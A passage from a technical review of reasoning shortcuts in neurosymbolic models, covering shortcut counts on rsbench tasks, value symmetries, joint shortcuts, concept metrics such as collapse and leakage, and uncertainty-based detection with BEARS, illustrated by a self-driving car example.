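Both shortcuts get every training sum right. Shortcut A maps 2 and 4 to the same digit, and shortcut B maps 1 and 3 to the same digit, so neither is one-to-one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* considers only one-to-one mappings by default and therefore labels the task "shortcut-free", although its results list two shortcuts when this restriction is removed.

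The paper defends the restriction as natural for classification, where each input should have its own concept. The restriction describes the intended mapping well, but training on labels alone doesn't force the network to use every concept. The merged car and the Pathfinder models, which reduced everything to one informative dot, show how few concepts a network can use. A developer who wants a guarantee should run the search without the restriction.

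### Results on eight tasks

Takemura and colleagues applied their check to eight tasks from rsbench. Four use handwritten digits, CLE4EVR uses rendered 3D objects, Kandinsky uses coloured shapes, and SDD-OIA is a synthetic counterpart to the dashcam data of BDD-OIA. The solver stopped at 10,000 mappings. The repair algorithm in the last column started from the unrestricted count.

| Task | Variables | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Pins added by repair |
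|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |

Every search took less than 0.6 seconds on average. On the digit tasks, one or two pins removed all the shortcuts.

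The shortcut counts for the larger tasks are harder to interpret because Takemura and colleagues replaced the training data with two to eight synthetic examples and reduced Kandinsky from 18 concepts to 8. Fewer examples impose fewer constraints, so they allow at least as many shortcuts. A count of zero on a small sample would therefore hold for the full data, but a count of 10,000 might not, because the missing examples might rule out most of those mappings. The driving figures therefore don't show that the real driving task has thousands of shortcuts.

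The repairs are also less impressive there, because BDD-OIA needed 21 pins for 21 variables and Kandinsky needed 8 for 8, which amounts to labelling every concept.

The paper reports that the algorithm failed to finish within 100 steps on both CLE4EVR and SDD-OIA. Each step pins a variable that was still free, so it should finish after at most 8 pins on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA. The paper relates the SDD-OIA failure to the hardness of minimal repair, but that hardness is in finding the smallest set of pins, and pinning every variable always works. The implementation for these tasks probably differs from the algorithm as described.

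These counts all assume a fixed training set. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, instead studied how the risk of a shortcut depends on the complexity of the rules, the number of training examples and the range of functions the network can learn. Takemura and colleagues report that Yang's group also proved that abductive learning can lower this risk compared with standard neurosymbolic training. In abductive learning, the program finds sets of concept values that would explain the label, and the network trains on the set closest to its own prediction. The benefit depends on a suitable measure of closeness. A risk estimate could help researchers decide how much data to collect, which a count for a finished dataset can't do directly.

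### Value symmetries

A large count may exaggerate how much a task's shortcuts differ, since many can be the same mistake with the concept values renamed. Takemura and colleagues describe this with value symmetries, which are renamings that turn every valid mapping into another valid one. In the rotation example, moving every reading one step around the circle is a value symmetry that links all three mappings.

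Xu (2026) found in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that this definition doesn't fit the benchmarks. The definition applies one renaming to a single set of values shared by all the variables. But in the default version of CLE4EVR, an object has one of two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes, and renaming "red" and "cube" together makes no sense.

The CLE4EVR rule requires two objects to match in colour, shape and material, and 12 combinations of attribute values satisfy it (2 × 3 × 2). Xu first made the original definition fit the task by numbering each attribute's values from 0 and treating equal numbers as the same value. Only one non-trivial renaming then preserved the rule, and it linked the 12 solutions in 6 pairs. The 12 solutions form 66 possible pairs, so the other 60 (90.91%) appeared unrelated.

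When each attribute had its own renaming, symmetries linked all 12 solutions and the figure fell to 0%. The first result also depended on the order in which a configuration file listed the shapes, because reordering them could change which shape the renaming left unchanged. Xu doesn't dispute the counts that Takemura and colleagues published, but points out that their figure of 5,759 for CLE4EVR assumes eight shared values, while the task has ten values of four different types. Their paper doesn't explain how to convert between the two.

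Even the corrected version misses the standard example. A value symmetry changes the values of concepts but never exchanges the concepts, so it can't turn "pedestrian" into "red light". No value symmetry links the three concept vectors for "stop" either, because flipping "pedestrian", "red light" or both always turns one of these vectors into the vector for "go". Value symmetries can help to group shortcuts, but their absence doesn't mean that a task is safe.

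### When the program is learned too

So far, the symbolic program has been fixed, but some models learn it together with the concepts. Both can then be wrong in ways that cancel out. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*.

Their example is a model that predicts whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contains even-even, odd-odd and odd-even pairs, but no even-odd pairs. A model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct labels for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but it gives −1 instead of 1 on an even-odd pair. The learned concepts have lost most of the information about the digits, and the learned program computes a difference rather than the parity of a sum.

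Learned concepts don't come with names, so the definition of a correct model has to be more lenient than it is for a fixed program. Bortolotti and colleagues accept a model if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and reversible renaming, and its program undoes these changes. By this standard, a car with swapped concepts would be acceptable if it also learned a program that accounts for the swap. Joint shortcuts are all the other combinations of concepts and program that fit the training data.

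Joint shortcuts far outnumber ordinary ones. For the parity task with digits from 0 to 4, the paper gives 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones. A direct count gives 179 ordinary shortcuts instead of 64. A shared recogniser trained on every pair can either preserve the parity of each digit, in 3^3 × 2^2 = 108 ways, or reverse it, in 2^3 × 3^2 = 72 ways. One of these 180 relabellings is the correct one, and the other 179 are shortcuts. The published figure must therefore come from a different way of counting, but the joint count is hundreds of times larger in either case.

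Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that if the count of deterministic joint shortcuts is zero, the task has no mixed ones either, and any model that fits the data as well as possible has learned acceptable concepts and an acceptable program. The proof makes the two usual assumptions and also assumes that spreading probability over several concept vectors never makes the program more confident in a label than putting all the probability on one of them.

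Their experiments suggest how much labelling it can take to escape joint shortcuts. They trained a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and learns how to combine them, on the parity task without even-odd pairs. On the missing pairs, its F1 score for labels, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.01. The score rose to 0.40 with labels for all the concepts, and reached 0.97 only when they also supervised the program directly.

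### From the task to the trained network

All these methods examine which shortcuts a task permits. Two networks with the same architecture, rules and training data have the same shortcut count, even if one has learned the right concepts and the other hasn't.

Models often learn bad concepts when a task has a positive shortcut count. Bortolotti and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, with the correct program supplied, on two digit tasks with a shared recogniser and every digit pair in the data. The count, which can be computed before any training, is zero for addition and high for parity. After training, the concept score was 0.99 on addition but 0.43 on parity, although the label score on parity was 0.99.

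The analysis is much less informative about where a network will go wrong. Xu trained models on rsbench's digit arithmetic and found 94 wrong readings that left the label correct. All of them occurred where the digits multiply to 0, since one zero makes the other digit irrelevant. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, the errors moved from 0 to 7. But the analysis had also flagged 12 other target values as ambiguous for this architecture, and none of them produced such an error.

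About two-thirds of the 94 could be ordinary recognition errors that the zero happened to hide, rather than shortcuts in the strict sense, which relabel digits consistently. Xu estimated that 6.2 cases per model would occur if each model misread digits independently at its usual error rate, compared with the 9.4 observed.

A count of zero rules out shortcuts only for a model that fits the data as well as possible. On digit addition, the concept bottleneck model scored 0.98 on labels but only 0.74 on concepts when trained without a term that encourages it to spread its predictions over different concepts.

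The count also fails to predict the attack results of Richards and colleagues. With a shared recogniser, ten possible digits and training on every combination, the count is zero for adding two digits and about 67 million (2^2 × 8^8) for counting 3s and 4s. Yet the neurosymbolic models' advantage over the neural ones was about the same on both tasks when the counting task used three images.

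## How are shortcuts measured when concept labels are available?

A developer can check whether a network took a shortcut by comparing its predicted concepts with the true ones on a set of test images. The true concepts come from human annotators or, for synthetic images, from the software that generated them. Researchers usually condense this comparison into one or two numbers, and some shortcuts don't show up in those numbers.

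### Accuracy, F1, confusion matrix and collapse

Concept accuracy is the share of concept predictions that match the labels. It can be computed for each concept separately or, more strictly, for whole concept vectors, where an image counts as correct only if all its concept predictions are correct.

Accuracy can be misleadingly high when the concepts are rare. Suppose that 89% of dashcam images show neither a red light nor a pedestrian, 8% show only a red light, 2% show only a pedestrian, and 1% show both. The swapped car, which mistakes red lights for pedestrians and vice versa, errs only on the 10% of images that show exactly one of them, so it gets 90% of the concept vectors right.

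The F1 score corrects for this by leaving out the images where the model rightly reports that a concept is absent:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In 100 of these images, the swapped car's "pedestrian" concept has 1 hit, 8 false alarms and 2 misses, so its F1 is 2/12, or 0.17 (own calculation). On driving tasks, rsbench averages F1 over 21 concepts. On digits and shapes, it averages F1 over the possible values, so a rare digit counts as much as a common one.

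A concept confusion matrix has a row for each true concept vector and a column for each predicted one, and its entries show how often each pair occurs. A perfect model has nonzero entries only on the diagonal. The matrix shows which concepts a model confuses, but it becomes too large to read as the number of concepts grows. With 21 binary concepts, there are about two million possible vectors.

Concept collapse measures how far a model merges different true concepts into fewer predicted ones. Bortolotti and colleagues define it in rsbench as

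collapse = 1 − p / m

where m is the number of different concept vectors that occur in the test, whether as true or as predicted vectors, and p is the number that the model predicts at least once.

### The swapped car and the merged car

The two faulty cars show why one number isn't enough. Assume now that the four situations (neither hazard, pedestrian only, red light only, both) are equally frequent. The merged car reports "red light only" whenever it sees any hazard. Its scores and those of the swapped car are as follows (own calculation):

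| Score | Swapped car | Merged car |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Concept vectors correct | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy per concept, averaged | 50% | 62.5% |
| F1 per concept, averaged | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Different vectors predicted | 4 | 2 |
| Collapse | 0 | 0.5 |

Both faults lower concept-vector accuracy, but this measure doesn't distinguish between them, and the two averages differ on which car is worse. The averages also don't show that the merged car never reports a pedestrian, so its F1 is 0 for "pedestrian", compared with 0.8 for "red light".

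A developer who finds the swap can fix the model without retraining by exchanging the names of the two outputs. Renaming can't fix the merged car, because its concepts no longer show which hazard is present.

The same kind of disagreement appears with real driving images. In their 2025 study of joint shortcuts, Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog and a concept bottleneck model on BDD-OIA without concept labels. The concept F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.44 and 0.43, but collapse was 0.88 for DeepProbLog and 0.06 for the bottleneck model.

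That study also matched each model's predicted concepts to the true ones before scoring them, using the pairing with the highest correlation. This makes sense for a model that learns its own rules, since its concepts have no names. But for a model with a fixed program, matching would hide the fault that matters, and the swapped car would score 100%.

### When collapse misleads

Collapse doesn't detect a pure swap, as Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview. An rsbench task shows this in trained models. The model has to compute the parity of four bits, each shown as a handwritten digit, with a separate recogniser for each position. DeepProbLog had a label accuracy of 0.99 and a collapse of 0.01, but its concept accuracy was 0.51, no better than guessing.

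Bortolotti and colleagues take this 50% as a sign that the models favor neither the correct reading nor the flipped one. But if every run had learned one or the other, single runs would have scored close to 100% or 0%, and the standard deviation over the five runs was only 0.06. It seems more likely that each run flipped two of the four bits. Of the eight combinations of flips that leave the parity unchanged, including the one with no flips, six flip exactly two bits (own calculation).

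Collapse is also sensitive to stray predictions, since a vector counts as used even if the model predicts it only once. If the merged car predicted "pedestrian only" for a single image out of 10,000, its collapse would halve to 0.25.

This probably happened in another rsbench task, where the model reads eight digits and decides whether two equations hold. DeepProbLog's collapse was 0.01, which suggests it used all ten digits. But its concept accuracy was 0.11 and its concept F1 only 0.03. If the digits were about equally common and the model had spread its predictions evenly over them, both scores would have been around 0.11. The low F1 suggests that it predicted the same one or two digits for nearly every image. This may not have been a shortcut in the strict sense, since label accuracy was only 0.80.

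The opposite error is possible when there are many concepts. Suppose a test contains 100 different true vectors, and the model maps each one to a different vector outside those 100. The model has merged none of them, but m is 200 and p is 100, so collapse is 0.5. Only a value above 0.5 proves that the model predicted fewer different vectors than the test contained.

Reducing collapse doesn't necessarily improve the concepts either. In their 2025 study, Bortolotti and colleagues tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. On the parity of two-digit sums, it reduced collapse but didn't improve the concept F1.

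### What rsbench found in trained models

The main rsbench experiment compares five kinds of model on three tasks known to have shortcuts, with ten training runs for each. In the first task, the model adds two digits after training on pairs that leave the digits ambiguous. In the second, it decides whether images of coloured shapes follow a common pattern. In the third, SDD-OIA, it decides what a car may do in a rendered traffic scene.

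Two of the models, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, are neurosymbolic. Logic Tensor Networks reason with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The other three models learn for themselves how to predict the label. They are a concept bottleneck model, an ordinary neural network, and a small network on top of image features from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. Only the bottleneck model received concept labels, and it received few.

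The cells for the three tasks give label F1, concept F1 and collapse, in that order. The last column gives label F1 on driving scenes under new rules for an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency.

| Model | Digit sums | Shape patterns | Driving scenes | Driving, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.49 / 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.46 / 0.81 | 0.72 |
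| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 / 0.09 | 0.36 / 0.59 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Neural network | 0.57 / 0.07 / 0.29 | 0.72 / 0.33 / 0.17 | 0.93 / 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.47 |
| CLIP features | 0.62 / 0.04 / 0.48 | 0.99 / 0.32 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.43 / 0.23 | 0.81 |

No model scored above 0.61 on concepts, and a high label score did not predict a high concept score. The clearest case of a shortcut is DeepProbLog on digit sums, where it predicted nearly all the labels correctly but almost none of the digits. Its confusion matrix showed that it used only about half of the available digits.

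The concept scores of the last two models are less reliable because these models don't output concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues extracted the concepts with TCAV, which looks for a direction in the network's internal features that separates images with a concept from images without it. If no single direction separates them, TCAV can misjudge what the network has learned. They say in the main text that TCAV contributes to these models' low collapse, but in the appendix that it can lead to overestimates of collapse.

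Every model did worse under the ambulance's rules, but the size of the drop didn't follow the concept scores. The bottleneck model had the best concept score and the lowest label score under the new rules, while the model with CLIP features had the worst concept score and the highest label score. This comparison can't fairly test whether bad concepts cause the failures, because the purely neural models have no program that a developer could replace with the new rules. Only the two neurosymbolic models remain, but their concept scores are nearly the same, and the gap between their label scores under the new rules (0.10) is not much larger than the spread between runs (0.09 and 0.06). The experiment therefore supports the general warning about shortcuts, but a developer can't use it to predict how much performance a model with a given concept score will lose.

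### Information leakage

The scores above treat each concept prediction as a definite value, but networks usually output probabilities. The exact probabilities can cause information leakage, where a concept's output carries more information about the label, or about other concepts, than the true concept would.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Its concepts include the tumour's grade but not whether the cancer has spread, which also affects the right treatment. During training, the network may learn to encode signs of spread in its output for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change the information about spread too.

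The paper proposes two scores, both based on mutual information, I(a, b), which measures how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. The uncertainty itself is the entropy, H. For a true concept c, its predicted version ĉ and the label y, the concepts-task leakage is

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y) / H(y) − I(c, y) / H(y))

averaged over all concepts. The interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. It asks whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the two true ones do.

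To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues used interventions, in which a person replaces predicted concepts with their true values. This should help a model that uses its concepts as intended, but if the model relies on hidden information, the replacement removes that information and label accuracy can fall. Their intervention score is the accuracy of a final layer trained on true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own final layer when it receives true concepts. A score of 0 means that leakage did not reduce the second accuracy.

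In three cases, they compared pairs of models that ordinary scores could hardly tell apart:

| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (synthetic table) | 0.993 and 0.995 | 0.000 and 0.301 |
| dSprites (simple 2D shapes) | 0.993 and 0.992 | 0.000 and 0.139 |
| 3dshapes (rendered 3D shapes) | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.000 and 0.674 |

The leakage scores correctly identified the worse model in each pair. Across eight dataset settings, CTL's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, trains small networks to predict each true concept from the model's output for another concept. Its correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.82 and were significant in three settings. Only CTL outperformed the older score on every dataset, although the paper claims that both new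 scores did. In three settings, the older score correlated slightly better than ICL.

These results may not carry over to neurosymbolic models with a fixed program. If all the predicted concepts are replaced with true ones, the program always returns the right label, so the intervention score is 0 however bad the predicted concepts were. The models in these tests learned their final layer, which picks up the hidden information.

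The formula can still be applied to the two cars, assuming the four situations are equally frequent. The merged car's "red light" output is identical to the label "stop", which gives an average CTL of 0.31 (own calculation). The swapped car has a CTL of 0, because pedestrians and red lights are equally informative about the label, and its ICL is also 0. Leakage scores therefore fail to detect the swap, which is also the main weakness of collapse.

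Correcting one concept at a time would work better for such models. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the swapped car reports a red light. If a supervisor corrects only the "red light" output, the car registers no hazard and drives on. Correcting "red light" for every image lowers label accuracy from 100% to 75% for both cars. Correcting only "pedestrian" lowers it to 75% for the swapped car but leaves the merged car at 100%, so the two tests together can distinguish these faults.

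*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage isn't always a fault, because a model without it can't be accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained two models to identify bird species. The first could use only 22 concepts. The second, which was leaky, also had 500 unlabelled outputs and a training term that penalised wrong species labels after all the concepts had been corrected. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, against 47.6% for the other, and recognised the concepts about equally well. It also responded better to corrections. For a given species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important outputs, almost as many as two training runs of the model without leakage (4.5).

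This defence applies only if the leaked information can be separated from the part of the output that represents the concept, which is Espinosa Zarlenga's condition for calling leakage benign. A standard neurosymbolic model has no spare outputs, so if the rules omit something that affects the label, such as a fallen tree, the network can only signal it by misusing a named concept. For example, it might predict a red light when there is a fallen tree.

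A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.002 and an ICL of 0 for one architecture, compared with 0.052 and 0.012 for an ordinary bottleneck model. The first architecture scores lower because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, developed another score of this kind and found that its stability depended on the classifier they used to estimate it. They validated it mainly on synthetic data.

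### How many labels, and where to get them

Finding a consistent swap takes very few labels. In the example with rare hazards, one image in ten exposes the swapped car, so 44 random images have a 99% chance of including at least one such image (own calculation). A developer who picks an image with only a pedestrian needs just that one. It therefore makes sense to start with situations that the rules treat alike, which the methods for finding shortcuts before training can help identify. An extractor that fails only on a rare combination of concepts is much harder to catch.

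Preventing shortcuts by training on concept labels can take many more labels than measuring them. Marconato and colleagues warn that in the worst case, developers would have to label every possible combination of concepts, because a flexible network could learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get the others wrong. Processing each object separately reduces the number of labels needed, since a network that learns to read the digit 4 in one position can then read it in any other.

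In rsbench, the bottleneck model received 100 labelled examples for digit sums, 20 for shape patterns and about 700 for driving scenes. The digit labels covered only 3, 4, 8 and 9. The model's concept F1 on digit sums was 0.44, close to the 0.4 it would get by recognising those four digits perfectly and none of the other six. The labels may therefore have done little to help it recognise the other six.

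Researchers can use fewer labels by labelling only a few typical examples of each concept and training the network to assign new images to the concept whose examples they most resemble. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues describe a version by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), who proved that one labelled example per concept can reduce the shortcut count as much as full labelling. The proof assumes that images of the same concept form separate clusters in the network's internal features. According to the overview, both this method and full labelling prevented all shortcuts on benchmarks with digits, shapes and rendered objects, but neither did so on the real dashcam images of BDD-OIA.

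Vision-language models, which process images and text together, could supply concept labels at much lower cost. The overview advises caution, citing 2025 work by Debole and colleagues on the noise such labels can introduce, and by Wüst and colleagues on models that get even basic concepts wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) add that wrong labels may pass on the labelling model's biases and cause new shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that this approach also requires concepts that people can put into words and a model that understands the domain, which rules out some specialised tasks.

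Errors in machine-made labels can also distort the measurement. Random errors would lower the measured concept accuracy and might cause a false alarm, but systematic errors could hide a shortcut. If the labelling model labels every cyclist a pedestrian and the driving model has learned the same confusion, their outputs will match perfectly. Before relying on such labels, a developer should compare a sample with human labels, using a confusion matrix to see which concepts the labelling model mixes up.

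## Can a model's uncertainty reveal a shortcut without concept labels?

Uncertainty can show which concepts the training data don't determine, but only in models built to express it, and most neurosymbolic models aren't. If several groundings fit the rules and labels equally well, a sound model should spread its probability over all of them. It would be confident about a concept that has the same meaning under all of them, and unsure about a concept whose meaning differs between them. A developer could then see which outputs to distrust without any concept labels.

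Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) call this property shortcut awareness in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*. They also require the method to keep its predicted labels accurate without depending on expensive concept labels. In their version of the driving example, the car also recognises green lights. An aware model identifies green lights with high confidence, but for a real pedestrian it assigns a probability of one half to "pedestrian" and one half to "red light". It confuses the two hazards as badly as the swapped car does, but the user can see the confusion in its probabilities.

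How uncertain a model should be depends on which groundings its extractor can learn. If it can learn only the correct grounding and the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights, the model should respond to an image with only a pedestrian by assigning probability one half to "pedestrian only" and one half to "red light only". If it can learn any of the 27 relabellings that fit the car's rules, weighting them equally gives probability one third each to "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both" (own calculation).

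### Entropy, disagreement and calibration error

Concept entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the concept vectors c for an image x:

H(C | x) = − the sum of p(c | x) × log2 p(c | x) over all c

The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one vector, 1 bit if it splits it evenly between two, and 1.58 bits if it splits it evenly among three. Marconato and colleagues prove that the highest entropy a model can have while predicting every label correctly is the logarithm of the number of different vectors to which the fitting groundings map the true one. If the data pin down a concept vector, there is only one such vector, so the entropy must be 0.

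Disagreement needs an ensemble, meaning several networks trained for the same task. Average their concept distributions, then measure how far each member lies from the average with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The two quantities are linked:

entropy of the average = mean disagreement + mean entropy of the members

Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble is certain of "pedestrian only" and the other is certain of "red light only". Their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it from disagreement. If both members instead split evenly between the two concept vectors, the entropy is still 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement.

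The concept calibration error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence, averaged over the groups and weighted by group size. The swapped car is certain of every concept vector but gets only half of them right if the four traffic situations are equally frequent, so its error is 0.5. An aware car that splits its probability evenly on images with one hazard has an error of 0 if it breaks ties at random (own calculation).

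Entropy and disagreement require no labels, so a developer can compute them on any image. The concept calibration error, which requires concept labels, is useful for checking on a labelled benchmark whether a method's uncertainty can be trusted on other data.

### How BEARS makes its members disagree

BEARS, short for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts", replaces the concept extractor with an ensemble and trains the members one after another. The first trains as usual. Each later member t maximises

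log p_t(y | x) + γ1 × KL(p_t(C | x), average of members 1 to t) + γ2 × H(p_t(C | x))

The first term rewards correct labels. The second rewards concept predictions that differ from those of the ensemble so far, and the third rewards uncertainty in the new member's own concept predictions. Because the average includes the new member, the second term can't exceed log t, however extreme the predictions are. The developer sets the weights γ1 and γ2. The finished model averages its members' concept distributions.

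Suppose the first member is the merged car, which reports a red light for either hazard. Training then favors a second member that reports a pedestrian for either hazard, because the label is still "stop" and its concepts differ as much as possible from the first member's. Averaging the two gives each concept a probability of one half. Neither member has learned the right grounding, but the ensemble's uncertainty still shows which concepts are confused.

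Under the usual two assumptions, any concept distribution that gives perfect labels is a mixture of deterministic groundings, so an ensemble with enough varied members can reach the maximum entropy. The number of members needed may be impossibly large. For the dashcam task BDD-OIA, the paper's count of fitting groundings has more than 900 digits when written out (own calculation). The ensemble had 20 members on that task and five on the others. Marconato and colleagues argue that even two members help if they disagree strongly.

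Setting the weights γ1 and γ2 too low tended to make the members converge on one shortcut, while setting them too high could reduce label accuracy. The group chose the weights by label loss and ensemble diversity, which didn't require concept labels either.

### What BEARS achieved

Marconato and colleagues tested BEARS on DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and Semantic Loss, which trains a network with a penalty for breaking the rules. The table gives averages over five runs on MNIST-Half, the task with four training sums of digits from 0 to 4. The last column is for sums absent from training.

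| Model | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept calibration error | The same, new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| with BEARS | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| with BEARS | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| with BEARS | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

BEARS roughly halved the calibration error without lowering label accuracy. It didn't improve the concepts, and label accuracy on new sums stayed below 10% with or without it. Label confidence didn't reveal the problem, since ordinary DeepProbLog had a label calibration error of only 0.02 on the training sums.

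The accuracy and calibration error columns are inconsistent. A model that is always certain and gets 43% of its concepts right has a calibration error of 0.57, not the 0.69 in the table. The paper may have computed accuracy and calibration on different bases. The comparison between methods should still hold, because the paper scored every method the same way.

General-purpose calibration methods did much worse. An ordinary deep ensemble, whose members don't have to disagree about concepts, had errors between 0.64 and 0.69. The lowest error from any competing method on the training sums was 0.55.

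The group also plotted each model's uncertainty about whether an image showed a given digit, averaged over all images. With BEARS, the model was unsure about every digit except 0. Its uncertainty about 1 is warranted. The training sums ensure that the model reads every real 1 correctly, but under one of the task's two shortcuts it also reads a 3 as a 1, so the output "1" is unreliable.

On BDD-OIA, BEARS lowered DeepProbLog's average concept calibration error from 0.84 to 0.58. Concept F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.42, and label F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.70. An error of 0.58 is still very large, so the uncertainty remains a rough guide at best on real driving images.

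A more practical test used coloured shapes. DeepProbLog started with concept labels for ten red squares, and each round added labels for the ten objects with the highest concept entropy. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 labelled objects. Without BEARS, it levelled off at about 75%, no better than when the objects to label were chosen at random. The ordinary model's entropy apparently did not help to find the concepts that needed correction.

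### Why a single network usually can't hedge

DeepProbLog and Scallop normally predict each concept separately for a given image and multiply the probabilities. With this independence assumption, reasoning requires much less computation, but the model can't express the uncertainty that an aware model needs.

Take the image with only a pedestrian again. The model should give one half to "pedestrian only" and one half to "red light only", so each of the two concepts has a probability of one half. If the model predicts them independently, it multiplies these halves:

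| Concept vector | Desired probability | Independent concepts |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| pedestrian only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| red light only | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| both | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "stop" | 1 | 0.75 |

A quarter of the probability goes to "neither", for which the program derives "go". Training penalises this because the correct label is "stop". To predict "stop" with certainty, an independent model must assign probability 1 to at least one hazard. It can then divide its probability between "pedestrian only" and "both", but not between the two single-hazard cases.

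van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that the usual training objectives push independent models towards overconfidence. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) doubted that this matters in typical settings. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, reply that the problem behind this objection contains no shortcuts, and they tested one that does.

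In their task, the model sees two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and predicts whether the digits differ. One network reads both images, so the only shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The model learned the labels in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it learned the swapped digits, with high confidence. Hedging hurts the model's predictions even more here than in the car example, because giving 0 and 1 equal probability for each image makes both labels equally likely.

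The group then trained a network that takes both images together and has one output for each of the four digit pairs. The training target split probability evenly over all pairs consistent with the label. This network got the labels right and, when the digits differed, gave a probability of 0.5 to each of the two possible pairs. An independent model trained on the same target learned nothing. The paper also proves that independent models can be shortcut-aware only in extremely rare cases.

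The even split can make a network uncertain even when no shortcut exists, a drawback that this small task does not show. In digit addition, for example, there is no shortcut if the training data include every pair and both digits share one recogniser. But ten digit pairs add up to 9, so the even split would train the network to give each of them a probability of 0.1. Its output would then have 3.3 bits of entropy, even though ordinary training can identify the digits (own calculation).

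Developers can get around the independence assumption by changing the program. For example, they could add a hidden coin toss to the car's rules, with heads meaning "pedestrian only" and tails "red light only". Van Krieken and colleagues accept that DeepProbLog and Scallop allow this, but point out that shared benchmarks come with fixed programs, so in practice nobody adds such facts. BEARS gets around the assumption by averaging the predictions of an ensemble. Each member can be independent and certain, but if one predicts only a pedestrian and another only a red light, their average is no longer independent and still gives "stop" a probability of 1.

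In Pathfinder, Richards and colleagues found the fixed circuit of dots by eye. Because they used Scallop, low entropy in a single model would not have been evidence that the dots were real. Training several models and comparing their circuits might have been more informative, because the real dots are in the same place for every model, while an arbitrary circuit could change from run to run.

### Diffusion models and averaging over symmetries

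A single network can also express the dependence between concepts if it predicts them in stages. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion process that starts with all concepts masked and reveals a few at a time, taking into account those already revealed. For the pedestrian image, such a model could reveal "pedestrian" as present or absent with equal probability. If "pedestrian" were absent, the next step would reveal "red light" as present, so "neither" would never occur. Repeating the process many times estimates the probability of each concept vector.

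Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, compute the aware distribution directly from the rules. They take a group G of reversible relabellings that leave every label unchanged, apply each of them to the trained model's output, and average the results:

new p(c | x) = (1 / size of G) × the sum of p(g⁻¹(c) | x) over all g in G

For the car, G might contain the identity and the swap of the two hazards. If the network is certain of "red light only", the swap turns this into "pedestrian only", and averaging the two gives each a probability of one half. The probability of "stop" doesn't change, because the relabellings only move probability between vectors with the same label. The method needs only one network and no retraining.

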